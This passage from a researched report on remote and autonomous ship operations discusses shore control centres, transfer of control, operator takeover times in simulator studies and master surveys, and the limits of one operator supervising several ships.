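In later trials over longer distances, a captain in Marseille steered a miniature tug in Rotterdam (The Maritime Executive's *Kotug Tests Remote-Control Tug* (2018)), and an operator about 400 kilometres away took a full-size tug about 12 kilometres through Tokyo Bay (MarineLink's *NYK Trials Remote Tug Operations* (2020)). Samsung combined remote control with automatic collision avoidance on a 300-ton tug, according to The Maritime Executive's *Demonstration of Autonomous and Remote-Controlled Ship Operations* (2020). These trials showed that the technology can work, but they didn't cover attaching the towing ropes, which Svitzer still didn't know how to do without a crew in November 2017.

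Uncrewed survey vessels have moved into regular work sooner, partly because much of their work is collecting data. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026) describes how the survey company Ocean Infinity has moved specialists ashore. They control survey equipment, look out for marine mammals and check data from land, while operators monitor the vessels and intervene when necessary. The teams ashore can also call in an expert without flying anyone to the ship.

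Haagensen is an Ocean Infinity executive and gives no figures for failures or interventions. But he acknowledges that the work is more demanding in some ways, because nobody can walk over and repair a failed part. The company has to plan how it would recover a vessel.

The most detailed ferry evidence that looks independent also comes from industry. Man and Persson, who work for the equipment maker ABB, visited Nordic ferries and shore centres and gathered the views of 44 professionals. At one centre, each workstation had up to 13 screens, and their systems worked in different ways. One centre lost its connection while the researchers were there. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half the alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a power failure could set off hundreds of alarms at once.

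These alarm figures come from ferries that still had crews. Moving the screens ashore without first repairing the sensors and combining the alarms would give a shore operator just as many messages and fewer ways to check them. Engineers at one centre already spent a lot of time asking the crew what was happening on board. With no crew to ask, they would need more cameras and sensors.

A control room designed for the job would show one combined list of alarms, with the most urgent first and related ones grouped together. It would keep the view ahead, the radar and the state of the link in fixed places. It would have physical levers for steering, since Man and Persson also found that tablet controls raised concerns about precision and the lack of tactile feedback. None of this requires new technology, but equipment from several manufacturers has to work together.

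### If someone breaks into the centre

An intruder in a control centre may be able to reach every ship connected to it. The intruder might block the link, change what the operators see or send commands to the ships. Blocking is the easiest to notice, and it triggers the ship's response to a lost link. False information is harder to detect because the operator may make sensible decisions about a situation that doesn't exist.

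IMO wants the centre to keep out unauthorised people. It also wants the ship and centre to check that data comes from an authorised source and hasn't been changed on the way. These checks need not slow the link much. In the harbour trial by Bokern and colleagues, commands took 283 milliseconds both with and without an encrypted connection. But encryption doesn't help if an intruder has taken over an authorised operator's account.

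Software on the ship can add further protection by rejecting dangerous commands, such as full speed inside a harbour, but it must still accept unusual orders in an emergency. The owner also needs a way to cut off a compromised control centre and either operate the ship from another centre or let the ship enter a fallback state.

### Moving control between stations

Control also moves between stations in ordinary work, for example when a ship passes from an ocean desk to a harbour desk. A safe transfer might go like this:

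1. The first operator offers control, and the second station loads the route, the active alarms and the current mode.
2. The second operator sets their levers to match the ship's actual rudder and engine settings. Otherwise the ship could go from half ahead to stop at the moment of transfer.
3. The second operator accepts, and the controller on the ship checks their identity and the quality of their link.
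4. The controller switches to the second station and rejects further steering commands from the first.
5. Both stations and the ship show who now has control.

Under the Code, only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and the ship should never be without control during a transfer. This is easier to achieve if the controller on the ship keeps the record of which location has control. If the operators at the two stations settled the transfer between themselves and the link failed partway through, each might think the other was steering.

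IMO also wants transfers of control to work when a station or a whole centre has failed. After a fire or power cut, there may be nobody at the first station who can offer control, so a backup station has to be able to claim it. An intruder could try to use the same procedure to seize the ship. An owner can reduce that risk by requiring a second person to approve the claim, but the ship then has to operate on its own until that person answers.

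## Taking over control in time

In a routine transfer of control between two stations, both operators can prepare beforehand. An operator who has to take over because the automation can't handle a situation may have been reading an engine report a moment earlier. Whether that operator prevents an accident depends on how much time they need and how much they have.

### From the first sign of trouble to a turning ship

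Take the crossing encounter again, with another motor ship 4 miles away on a collision course, and suppose the software finds no avoiding manoeuvre that it may carry out alone. Six steps lie between that problem and a safe passage:

1. Detect: the software recognises that it can't handle the situation.
2. Alert: it sounds an alarm ashore, and the operator notices.
3. Orient: the operator works out which ship needs help, what is around it and what it is doing.
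4. Decide: the operator chooses a manoeuvre.
5. Act: the operator takes control and gives the order.
6. Wait: the rudder moves and the ship begins to turn.

Orienting is usually the longest step that depends on the operator, who has to rebuild all three levels of situational awareness, possibly from nothing. An operator who skips this step can move a lever within seconds, but may turn the ship towards a boat they haven't seen.

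The time budget starts when an operator is called and ends at the last moment when they can still prevent harm. The ship's slow response shortens this budget by making that last moment earlier. At half a degree per second, a 40-degree turn takes 80 seconds and uses about as much distance as an instant turn made 40 seconds later. An operator can therefore give the right order before the ships meet and still be too late.

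### Handover and takeover

In a handover, the automation detects a problem and passes control to a person. In a takeover, a person detects the problem and takes control without being asked. The example above is a handover. If the software had mislabelled the crossing ship as a buoy, the danger would have been the same, but no alarm would have sounded and the operator would have had to take over.

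A takeover is harder when no alarm sounds, because the operator must also detect the danger. The time left to respond shrinks from the moment the danger arises, even if nobody has noticed it. The display may also make the system's mistake look correct, because the software that made the mistake draws the symbols. The operator then has to overrule, on their own judgment, a system that has usually been right.

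Operators may also be wrong to overrule the system, as some officers were in the Storfjorden simulator experiment. A good takeover record therefore has to include the times when the operator correctly left the system in control.

### The canal ferry experiment

The most direct evidence on ships comes from a simulator study at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people supervise simulated vessels and intervene twice, first in a handover and then in a takeover. They used a randomized factorial design, varying five conditions in different combinations to estimate the effect of each one.

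Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had less time or lacked decision support. Gamers and navigators both had useful skills, and neither group did better than the other. Longer monitoring made participants more bored but only slightly affected their performance.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) used the collision data from this experiment to study the errors in more detail. The p-values below are for how long participants took to assume control. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

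| Condition | What the researchers compared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 16 licensed navigators, 16 gamers | 0.99 |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | 0.16 |
| Vessels to supervise | One or three | 0.04 |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Below 0.0001 |
| Decision support | With or without a warning | 0.007 |

The vessel was a digital copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots, a situation its software could not handle. The second boat hit the ferry unless the participant took control within the 20 or 60 seconds available. In some trials, the participant saw an on-screen request to take over, which made the task much like a handover. In the others, the participant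 had to notice the second boat unaided.

With 60 seconds, every participant took control in time, whatever the other conditions. With 20 seconds, the share who did so was:

| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | 75% | 0% |

Averaged over both time limits, these figures imply that 6 per cent of takeovers came too late with a warning and 31 per cent without one. The difference between watching one ferry and watching three was also 25 percentage points. Operators took over in time in most trials when they either had no warning or had three ferries to watch, but none did when they faced both and had only 20 seconds.

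The percentages come from very few trials. If the researchers spread the 32 trials evenly over the eight combinations, each combination had only four, and four failures out of four are compatible with a true success rate of about 50 per cent. An even spread would give six late takeovers, but Cheng and colleagues elsewhere count ten sessions in which the collision came before the takeover. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size. The three-ferry condition also had 15 other boats on the canal instead of fewer than ten, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more ferries from the effect of more traffic.

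Taking control in time also did not guarantee doing it well. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if the ferry was still further from both boats than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres. Using a Bayesian network, a model that links the conditions to the probability of each error, they estimated the chance of an adequate takeover at 69 per cent with 60 seconds available and 20 per cent with 20 seconds. They counted the steering that followed as adequate if the participant had a plan and stayed clear of both boats, and estimated the chance of this at 12 per cent. Three collisions happened after the participant had taken control.

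The finding on boredom applies to short watches. Thirty minutes is an eighth of a four-hour watch, and every participant knew they were in an experiment. Cheng and colleagues found that monitoring time mattered mainly in combination with the time available, and suggest giving operators suitable side tasks to keep them alert. That might help on a quiet night, but the operator would have to break off the side task when the alarm sounds.

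Remote operators may still need sea experience despite the gamers' results. Participants moved a small ferry by joystick at walking pace, with the danger a few boat lengths away, which required little of the judgement that an officer uses when two large ships are still miles apart. The result also changed during publication. An earlier version, *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), reported that skill made a difference in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, and that it favoured gamers.

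The experiment also cannot show how much harder a takeover is than a handover, because every participant did the handover first. By the takeover, they had practised and had good reason to expect trouble. Comparing trials with and without the warning is a fairer test, and the warning clearly helped in that comparison.

### What captains remember

Merchant ships have long had a similar handover, when the officer of the watch calls the master to the bridge. Like a person taking over from an autonomous system, the master has not been controlling the ship until then. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, used this similarity to estimate how long a person needs to take over. They surveyed 47 master mariners, 38 of whom had been called in an emergency, about 11 times each on average. The most common reasons were a risk of collision, technical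 faults, heavy traffic and bad weather.

The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Nine masters gave 5 minutes for an emergency. A container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. More experienced masters did not report being any faster.

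In the same survey, the masters recalled needing an average of 3.1 minutes to respond to their most stressful call, with a time budget of 8.1 minutes. For their most recent call, the averages were 3.2 and 10.3 minutes. They seem to have responded at about the same speed whatever the urgency, probably because they learned how urgent the call was only when they got to the bridge.

In the most stressful calls, masters had on average 5 minutes more than they needed, but the averages don't show how many had less time than they needed. For example, a master who needed 10 minutes in a situation that allowed 8 would have been too late.

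The masters rated handovers from officers as more effective than information from equipment. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, nine as partly effective and one as ineffective. For the bridge's alarms and messages, 18 chose effective, eight partly effective and 11 ineffective. An officer can tell the master that the other ship hasn't answered the radio and that the engine has been sluggish since noon, while an alarm usually reports one thing. The officer can also keep steering while the master's eyes adjust to the dark.

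These figures come from memory, and people are poor at judging time under stress. Wróbel and colleagues circulated the survey through shipping companies and seafarers' associations, so they don't know how many people declined to answer. Masters whose ships had accidents may have been less likely to take part. What the masters recalled also depended on the question. They didn't mention fire when asked why they had been called, but some named it when asked about their most stressful call.

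A remote operator may take over faster or slower than these masters did. The operator is probably sitting near the controls, so doesn't have to walk to them. But the masters had been living on their ships, could feel them moving and had an officer to ask. An operator ashore may know the ship only from a screen and, if nobody is aboard, has to work out what has happened from the automation's information alone.

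### Why some studies measure seconds

Takeover times are much shorter in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take back control from an automated car. It cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.7 seconds, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. The measured time typically ends when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. A driver can brake before understanding much of the situation, and braking is often the right response. On a ship, most of the delay comes from working out which way to move the lever.

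van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, measured something closer to orientation. They trained 22 students to supervise a simulated dynamic positioning system. The students watched nine readings, such as wind and thruster power, and when an alarm sounded they had to choose one of six responses, from doing nothing to abandoning the operation. In half of the trials they spent the two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task.

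In a task with nine numbers and written rules for interpreting them, people took an average of 25 seconds to choose correctly after a two-minute distraction, compared with 15 seconds when they had been watching throughout. Without any aid, the share of correct choices fell from 80 to 58 per cent after the distraction.

Experiments on highly automated inland vessels by Shyshova, Gadhavi and colleagues in 2024 gave times in a similar range. According to Christensen and colleagues, the experiments suggest that a takeover can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Hornig, Moser and colleagues used the same results to set a preparation time of 40 seconds for their design in *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels*. Their simulated vessel is 105 metres long and travels at 2.5 metres per second, so it moves almost its own length in that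 time.

| Source | What the clock measures | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, cars | From the request to the first deliberate steering or braking | 2.7 seconds |
| van der Kleij and colleagues, dynamic positioning | From the alarm to the correct choice | 15 seconds, or 25 after an interruption |
| Inland-vessel experiments | Taking control in simplified scenarios | More than 20 seconds |
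| Wróbel and colleagues, merchant ships | From the call to being ready to decide, including the walk | 2.9 minutes |

The figures are compatible because they cover different parts of the process. It seems plausible that an operator who is already watching the right ship could take over in under a minute. Porathe thinks an operator who has been busy with another task is more likely to need minutes, and nothing in the table supports planning for less.

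### What a delay costs in the crossing encounter

In the worked encounter, the distance between the ships shrinks by 0.283 nautical miles every minute. A 40-degree turn to starboard swings their relative motion by half as much, 20 degrees. If own ship makes that turn after t minutes:

CPA = (4 − 0.283 × t) × sin 20°

As before, this assumes an instant turn. The last column shows how far the ship would have to turn to pass a full mile away.

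| Delay | Distance left (nautical miles) | CPA after a 40-degree turn | Turn needed for a 1-mile CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.4 | 29 degrees |
| 2.9 minutes, the masters' average in an emergency | 3.2 | 1.1 | 37 degrees |
| 6.1 minutes, their average for a routine call | 2.3 | 0.8 | 52 degrees |
| 10 minutes, the longest emergency estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 | 117 degrees |

After 10 minutes, the turn that would have opened a gap of 1.4 miles opens only 0.4 miles, or about 700 metres. In theory, a 117-degree turn would restore the mile, but at half a degree per second it would take almost four minutes, and the ships would be only four minutes from colliding.

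By the same formula, if the owner wants a 40-degree turn to give a CPA of at least 1 mile, the turn has to happen within 3.8 minutes. If the software needs 20 seconds to recognise that it can't cope and the ship takes 40 seconds to turn, the operator has 2.8 minutes to notice the alarm, orient, decide and act. An operator who matched the masters' average would pass just under a mile away.

Planning around an average is a problem partly because takeover times are usually skewed, with a few people taking far longer than the rest. Liang and colleagues report this pattern for drivers. If nine operators take 2 minutes and a tenth takes 11, the average is 2.9 minutes. Extending the time allowed from 2.8 to 4 minutes would help none of them, because nine already have enough time and the tenth would still have far too little. The time allowed has to cover slow responses, or the ship needs a way to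 stay safe without a response.

### Earlier alerts

The simplest way to give operators more time is to alert them sooner. In the crossing encounter, an alert four minutes earlier would come when the ships were 5.1 miles apart and would raise the time budget from 2.8 to 6.8 minutes, which would be enough for most of the masters in the survey.

Software has to predict further ahead to give an earlier alert, which makes its predictions less accurate. If the error in its estimate of the other ship's speed stays the same, predicting twice as far ahead doubles the uncertainty in the passing distance. The other ship may also turn in the meantime. More alerts will therefore concern encounters that would have resolved without action, and operators learn to discount the alerts.

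Liang and colleagues found the same trade-off in cars. Results improve when the time budget is longer than the driver needs, but get worse when it is unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They also tend to respond more slowly when they have more time, which uses up part of any extra time. The review proposes an adaptive budget that predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer.

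Porathe's idea of operator readiness levels would do something similar ashore. Each operator would have a scheduled level with a maximum response time, and the ship's automation would receive this information. An operator following a port entrance might have to respond within seconds, while one with a ship on the open ocean might have minutes. The automation could then alert the operator earlier when the scheduled level allowed a longer response time. An operator who is tired or has gone to help a colleague may take longer than the scheduled maximum, and the schedule wouldn't show this.

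### Staged alarms

A staged alarm system can alert the operator early without demanding immediate action. Hornig and colleagues designed one for inland vessels whose automatic steering follows a set path and ignores obstacles. Every 5 seconds, the software predicts the vessel's position 50 seconds ahead. The 50 seconds cover the 40 seconds of preparation, the 5 seconds between checks and 5 seconds for the calculation. The software then searches for a safe path over the next 500 metres from that position.

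The level is green if the planned route is clear. It turns yellow if the vessel will have to leave its route or pass uncomfortably close to something, and the skipper should then get ready to take control. It turns red if the software finds no path that keeps clear a rectangle around the vessel, twice its length and twice its width. The skipper should then take control at once.

Starting the calculation from the point where the person will be ready is a sensible way to build human delay into an alarm. It also shows how much depends on the yellow stage, because once the level turns red, a skipper who needs the full 50 seconds can no longer keep the whole zone clear by steering alone. Some margin remains because the zone is larger than the vessel and the software doesn't count on braking, but a skipper who ignores yellow until the level turns red has already lost part of that margin.

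The researchers tested the system in three simulated situations: an oncoming vessel, an overtaking manoeuvre with oncoming traffic, and a blocked waterway. The system gave warnings in all three. The tests show that the alarm sounds 50 seconds ahead, but because no people took part, they don't show whether skippers would use that time well.

The cruise ship *Viking Sky* shows how an early stage can fail. In Porathe's account, based on the interim accident report, the ship's diesel generators gave 18 alarms for low lubricating oil between five and nine in the morning of 23 March 2019. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the generators began to shut down automatically to prevent damage, and by 13:58 the ship had lost all power. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding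 before the crew got it moving again.

The crew had more than four hours' warning, but the alarms showed only an oil level, not that the ship could lose all propulsion near a lee shore. A useful early warning would have grouped the 18 alarms and shown that consequence. Such a warning also has to stay on the screen until somebody has dealt with the cause.

### Structured briefings

The masters' ratings of their officers suggest that a good briefing shortens orientation. Porathe has sketched a screen intended to give the operator a similar briefing. When an alarm sounds, it shows the type of problem, the view from the ship, the weather, the software's analysis and the available actions. A shrinking pie chart shows how long the operator has before the ship acts by itself. For the crossing encounter, the text might read: "Ship 4 miles to starboard, collision in 14 minutes. We give way. Fishing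 boat blocks the starboard turn. Slowing to 6 knots in 30 seconds unless you choose otherwise."

The dynamic positioning experiment tested one part of such a briefing. In half the trials, arrows marked the readings that had risen or fallen significantly. After an interruption, the arrows raised the share of correct choices from 58 to 78 per cent, almost the level of people who had not been interrupted. They saved only about two and a half seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues think this is because the arrows showed what had changed but didn't remind people what they had been doing and why. A briefing for a ship should therefore include the purpose of the current manoeuvre as well as the latest changes.

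The arrows did not help the students when they had been watching throughout. It may be best to show a full briefing only to operators who have been away from the ship, and to let those who have been following it go straight to the controls.

Porathe acknowledges that the screen depends on the automation interpreting the situation correctly. If the automation classifies a burning boat as an ordinary one, the briefing will be wrong, even if it is clear and quick to read. An officer on the bridge can make the same mistake, but can also say that something looks odd. Nobody appears to have measured yet whether a screen like Porathe's gets operators back into the loop faster.

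### Keeping the ship safe in the meantime

The fourth remedy is to make the deadline less important. If own ship automatically slows to 6 knots as soon as the software alerts the operator, the CPA in the worked encounter rises to 1.3 miles, which is more than the operator would achieve by turning 40 degrees after 2.9 minutes. A real ship needs several minutes to lose that much speed, so the gain would be smaller, but the danger would still be decreasing while the operator assessed the situation.

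Christensen and colleagues designed their vision-language system for this interval. After an alert, the model either holds the vessel in position or picks one short, cautious movement from paths that other software has already checked for open water. It can't change the voyage plan, and the operator can override it at once with the joystick. In scenes with a fire, the model's choices took the vessel further from the flames than simple rules did when they ignored what the objects were. But it sometimes chose paths that human raters rejected, so a movement meant to gain time could create a problem.

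An automatic movement also changes the situation the operator is trying to understand. An operator who has just worked out that the other ship will pass ahead needs to know that their own ship has since slowed down, so the display has to show what the ship is doing and when that action will end. Porathe's rule is that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. If the operator doesn't respond, the ship carries on with its safest option.

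This remedy depends least of the four on how quickly a person can think, so it is the best protection against an operator who needs 10 minutes to take over. It works only where the ship has a safe option, which it may not have in a narrow channel with another vessel close behind. The owner then needs an operator who is already monitoring the ship when it enters the channel.

### When no alarm sounds

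All four remedies depend on the software detecting that it has a problem. If it has mislabelled the crossing ship as a buoy, it sends no early alert, yellow warning or briefing, and it does not slow the ship down.

A second system could turn some of these takeovers into handovers. Christensen and colleagues propose a fast monitor that compares each camera image with images from ordinary voyages and raises an alert when a scene looks unfamiliar. They have tested it on only a few examples. Such a monitor might detect a fire or a strange flag, but it could miss a ship mistaken for a buoy, because the scene could look entirely familiar. It would also miss anything the camera missed.

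Otherwise the operator has to notice the mistake while monitoring the ship. In the worked encounter, the turn has to start within about 3.1 minutes of the ships being 4 miles apart for them to pass a mile from each other. An operator who checks the radar picture every two minutes might first see the danger two minutes in, leaving little more than a minute to understand it, choose a manoeuvre and take control.

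## One operator supervising several ships

The business case for autonomous cargo ships depends on having one operator supervise several of them. The operator in the last example checked a single ship's radar picture every two minutes. But if a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking six ships takes three minutes, which is about as long as the operator has in that example before the ship must start turning.

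### Why owners want to share a crew

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or about five full-time people. If each ship has its own desk, the owner pays about five salaries per ship for the watch, which saves little compared with employing officers on a conventional bridge. If one desk covers three ships, the owner pays about 1.7 salaries per ship, and if it covers six, about 0.8.

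Savings on crew may still not be enough to make an autonomous ship pay off. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) cites a 2017 cost comparison of bulk carriers, which found that an autonomous ship pays off only if its hull is designed for cargo and not for people.

In inland shipping, a captain can also work on several barges in turn. Seafar's captains take control of a barge at critical points such as locks and disconnect once it has docked, so the shipping company pays only for the hours worked, according to Business in Antwerp's *Semi-autonomous inland shipping*. This is easier than dividing attention between ships that are all under way, though Seafar's captains can do that too. *Beyond Technology Scaling remote operations*, a company presentation (Kia, 2026), lists relief of the crew shortage first among the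 benefits.

An operator supervising several ships has too little to do most of the time but can suddenly have too much. Suppose each of six ships needs 15 minutes of help once every ten hours on average. In ten hours, the operator then has about 90 minutes of work and spends the other eight and a half hours watching ships that need no help. But the calls come at random, so two ships may need help at the same time.

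### Fan-out

Researchers in robotics faced the same question earlier. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long an operator needs to restore it to acceptable performance. If a robot can be left for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to five others like it in the meantime, or six in total.

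Their example was a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then waits for instructions. More obstacles shorten its neglect time, as heavier traffic does for a ship. Slowing the robot down lengthens its neglect time but delays its arrival. Neglect time also depends on the person, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

For the six ships above, the formula gives 600 ÷ 15 + 1 = 41 ships per operator. This is far too many, because the formula assumes that:

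- the ships are alike and independent of one another;
- each needs help just as the operator finishes with the one before, or can safely wait;
- the operator notices at once when a ship needs help;
- helping a ship takes no longer when there are more of them.

Olsen and Goodrich warned that the last assumption fails, since a person with more robots has more to remember and needs more effort to refocus on each one. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to a drone simulation. The estimated number of drones per operator fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators had lost track of which drones needed attention.

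Waiting for the operator is less of a problem for robots surveying an area, which lose some time, than for ships, which may collide. In simulations of survey robots, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest workable team was always at least as big as fan-out. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more accurate model than the usual ones based on neglect time, so the original formula is best treated as a rough guide.

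### When a second ship calls

A more useful figure for ships is the chance that another one calls while the operator is busy. If calls are random and independent, with N ships, an intervention of length s and an average of T between calls from each ship:

chance of another call = 1 − e^(−(N − 1) × s ÷ T)

With six ships, five others could need help while the operator is assisting one. (N − 1) × s ÷ T is then 5 × 0.25 ÷ 10 = 0.125, which gives about a 12 per cent chance that at least one of them will. The table also shows a busier case, such as coastal waters, where each ship needs help every two hours.

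| Ships per operator | One call per ship every 10 hours | One call per ship every 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 6 | 12% | 46% |
| 10 | 20% | 68% |

In the quieter case, a six-ship desk gets more than 5,000 calls a year, and another ship would call during 12 per cent of them, or roughly 600. On average, the second ship waits about half of the 15 minutes the first call takes. In the worked crossing encounter, the operator had 2.8 minutes from the alarm to the order. About four in five of the waiting ships would wait longer than that before the operator looked at them.

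### Fog, failed links and shared software

The calculation assumes that ships need help independently of one another, but a single cause often affects several at once. In fog, every ship in a strait can reach the limit of its cameras within minutes. If each of the six then needs help every half hour, the chance of another call during an intervention rises from 12 to 92 per cent. Jamming of satellite positioning would have a similar effect on all the ships in the area.

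A failed router ashore can cut off all six ships at once. When the link returns, the operator may find them all stopped in a fallback state. If each ship takes 15 minutes to deal with, the operator won't reach the last one for an hour and a quarter, and it may be drifting in the meantime.

Faults in shared software are harder to plan for. If the six ships' calls were independent, the other five would all call during the same intervention about once in 20,000 years. If a faulty update reached the whole fleet once a year, this could happen every year. The fault might also raise no alarm, for example if the update made every ship misjudge the same kind of buoy.

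Owners can reduce these risks by giving each operator ships in different waters, using more than one network and updating one ship before the rest. However, an operator whose ships are spread out has to keep several unrelated traffic pictures in mind and is less likely to know the local waters well.

### Simulator studies with one, three and six ships

Arholm tested the effect of the number of ships directly, at the Dutch institute MARIN. Thirteen men aged 21 to 72, among them students, mariners and shore-based traffic controllers, supervised one, three or six simulated ships in four half-hour sessions. The first session was uneventful. In the others, a ship approaching head-on broke COLREG, a vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, or the rudder failed. Lower figures are better in all three columns of results:

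| Ships | Participants | Workload rating | Awareness rating | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2.58 | 2.55 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 2.66 | 2.61 | 52 seconds |

Participants with six ships reported a significantly higher workload and lower awareness than those with one. No other differences between groups in these ratings were significant, nor were any in reaction time or closest point of approach. With four or five people in each group, chance could easily explain why the three-ship group reacted fastest and kept the widest distances on average, though this would fit the idea that one ship is too dull and six are too many. The awareness ratings are weak evidence, because they had no significant relation to how far participants stayed from other ships.

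The failures during the sessions are more informative than the averages. Every participant with more than one ship at some point concentrated on one of them for too long, and several unwatched ships ran aground or collided. Twice in the session without a planned incident, participants with six ships slowed one down by hand, turned to the others and came back to find it aground.

Some participants also gave orders to the wrong ship, which Arholm calls "ship confusion". Choosing a ship on the status display switched the radar to that ship but left the controls connected to the previous one. This led to at least one grounding. A better interface would switch every screen with one click, as a participant suggested, and show the ship's name on each.

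The interface makes it hard to say how much of the difficulty came from the number of ships. Participants needed eight clicks to see a closest point of approach, and alarms made no sound. Participants also didn't fully trust the automation. In the head-on encounter, only two waited long enough for the ship to act by itself. Each needless intervention takes attention from the other ships, so distrust lowers the number one person can supervise.

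*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) reports two Norwegian simulator exercises with gamers as novices and navigators as experts. Workload was also higher here with three ships than with one, and some display designs were particularly hard for the novices. In the canal-ferry experiment by Veitch and colleagues, performance fell with three vessels. The higher workload in the Norwegian exercises doesn't show that three ships are too many, because it isn't necessarily a problem if the operator was bored before.

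In a companion study from the same project, *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023) tracked where eight experienced navigators, half of them now traffic controllers, looked while watching a 12-minute recording of three cargo ships crossing the Oslofjord. The navigators looked mostly at the map. When one ship came onto a collision course with a leisure boat, five of the six navigators with usable eye data kept their gaze close to those two vessels. Less than a minute after that encounter, another of the three ships hit a dock at 10 knots.

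The participants could say what they would do but couldn't intervene, so the study measures attention, not performance. Høstmark and colleagues call for more research on tunnel vision when one person supervises several ships. The MARIN groundings suggest the concern is justified.

### Long quiet watches

Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, expects keeping the operator alert to be a bigger problem than the number of ships, because much of shipping is uneventful days in calm weather. The MARIN participants with one ship tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls within half an hour. Four participants said they couldn't do the job for more than an hour.

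Longer experiments have been done in other fields. In 2013 Mary Cummings and colleagues had people supervise several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. The second-best performer, only 1 per cent behind the best, was distracted for nearly a third of the session but did well by switching back to the task regularly. A planned routine of short checks may therefore be more realistic than asking for constant attention. On the six-ship desk described above, a call would come only every 100 minutes on average, so the watch would be duller than any in that experiment.

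Boredom matters most when no alarm sounds. Arholm cites a 2018 maritime study by Kayvan Pazouki and colleagues in which the automation failed without an alarm. Of the 12 participants, all but one of those without special training missed the failure. An operator supervising six ships has six systems that could fail this way.

There is less evidence on fatigue. Seafar limits captains to eight hours a day before another takes over, according to a leaflet from North Sea Region, a European funding programme. Operators ashore can also sleep at home, away from engine noise and rolling. But someone still has to watch the ships that sail at night. The MUNIN project suggested a chain of centres around the world, each working only in daylight. This would spare operators the night shift, but every ship would pass between centres several times a day, and at each handover the next operator might not learn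 about a minor fault. The MARIN sessions and the canal-ferry watches lasted at most half an hour, so they can't show what happens late in an eight-hour shift.

### Alarms from a whole fleet

As a rule of thumb for industrial control rooms, the British guide EEMUA 191 rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. If the limit is one every ten minutes across all ships, an operator supervising six could receive an average of only one alarm an hour from each. A single ship with as many alarms as the ferries that Man and Persson visited could take up an operator's whole attention.

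A single list of alarms from all the ships helps only if it is in the right order. Suppose one ship reports low oil pressure that will matter in 40 minutes, and a moment later another reports a crossing vessel that requires a turn in three minutes. Sorting by time left, rather than by arrival, puts the crossing vessel first. The software can also check for a shared cause. If six ships lose satellite positioning within a minute, one message about all six is more informative than six separate alarms, provided it also shows which ship is closest to danger.

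An alarm has to get the attention of an operator who is looking at another ship. At MARIN, the rudder failure only turned a panel red at the edge of the operator's view, and participants took 55 seconds on average to react. An audible alarm would help, and one the operator can feel might too. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised autonomous ground and air vehicles. Alerts they could feel, with or without a visual signal, gave them better awareness than visual alerts alone and didn't raise their workload. An operator supervising several ships would also need to know which ship the alert was for.

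### Quiet screens, second crews and emergency teams

The SEAMLESS project's system normally shows the crew only the most critical information about each ship. According to SINTEF, when a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to give the full overview that operators now have of *Reach Remote 1*. The partners behind the three Norwegian cargo ships are working on similar "traffic light" displays, WorkBoat365 reports.

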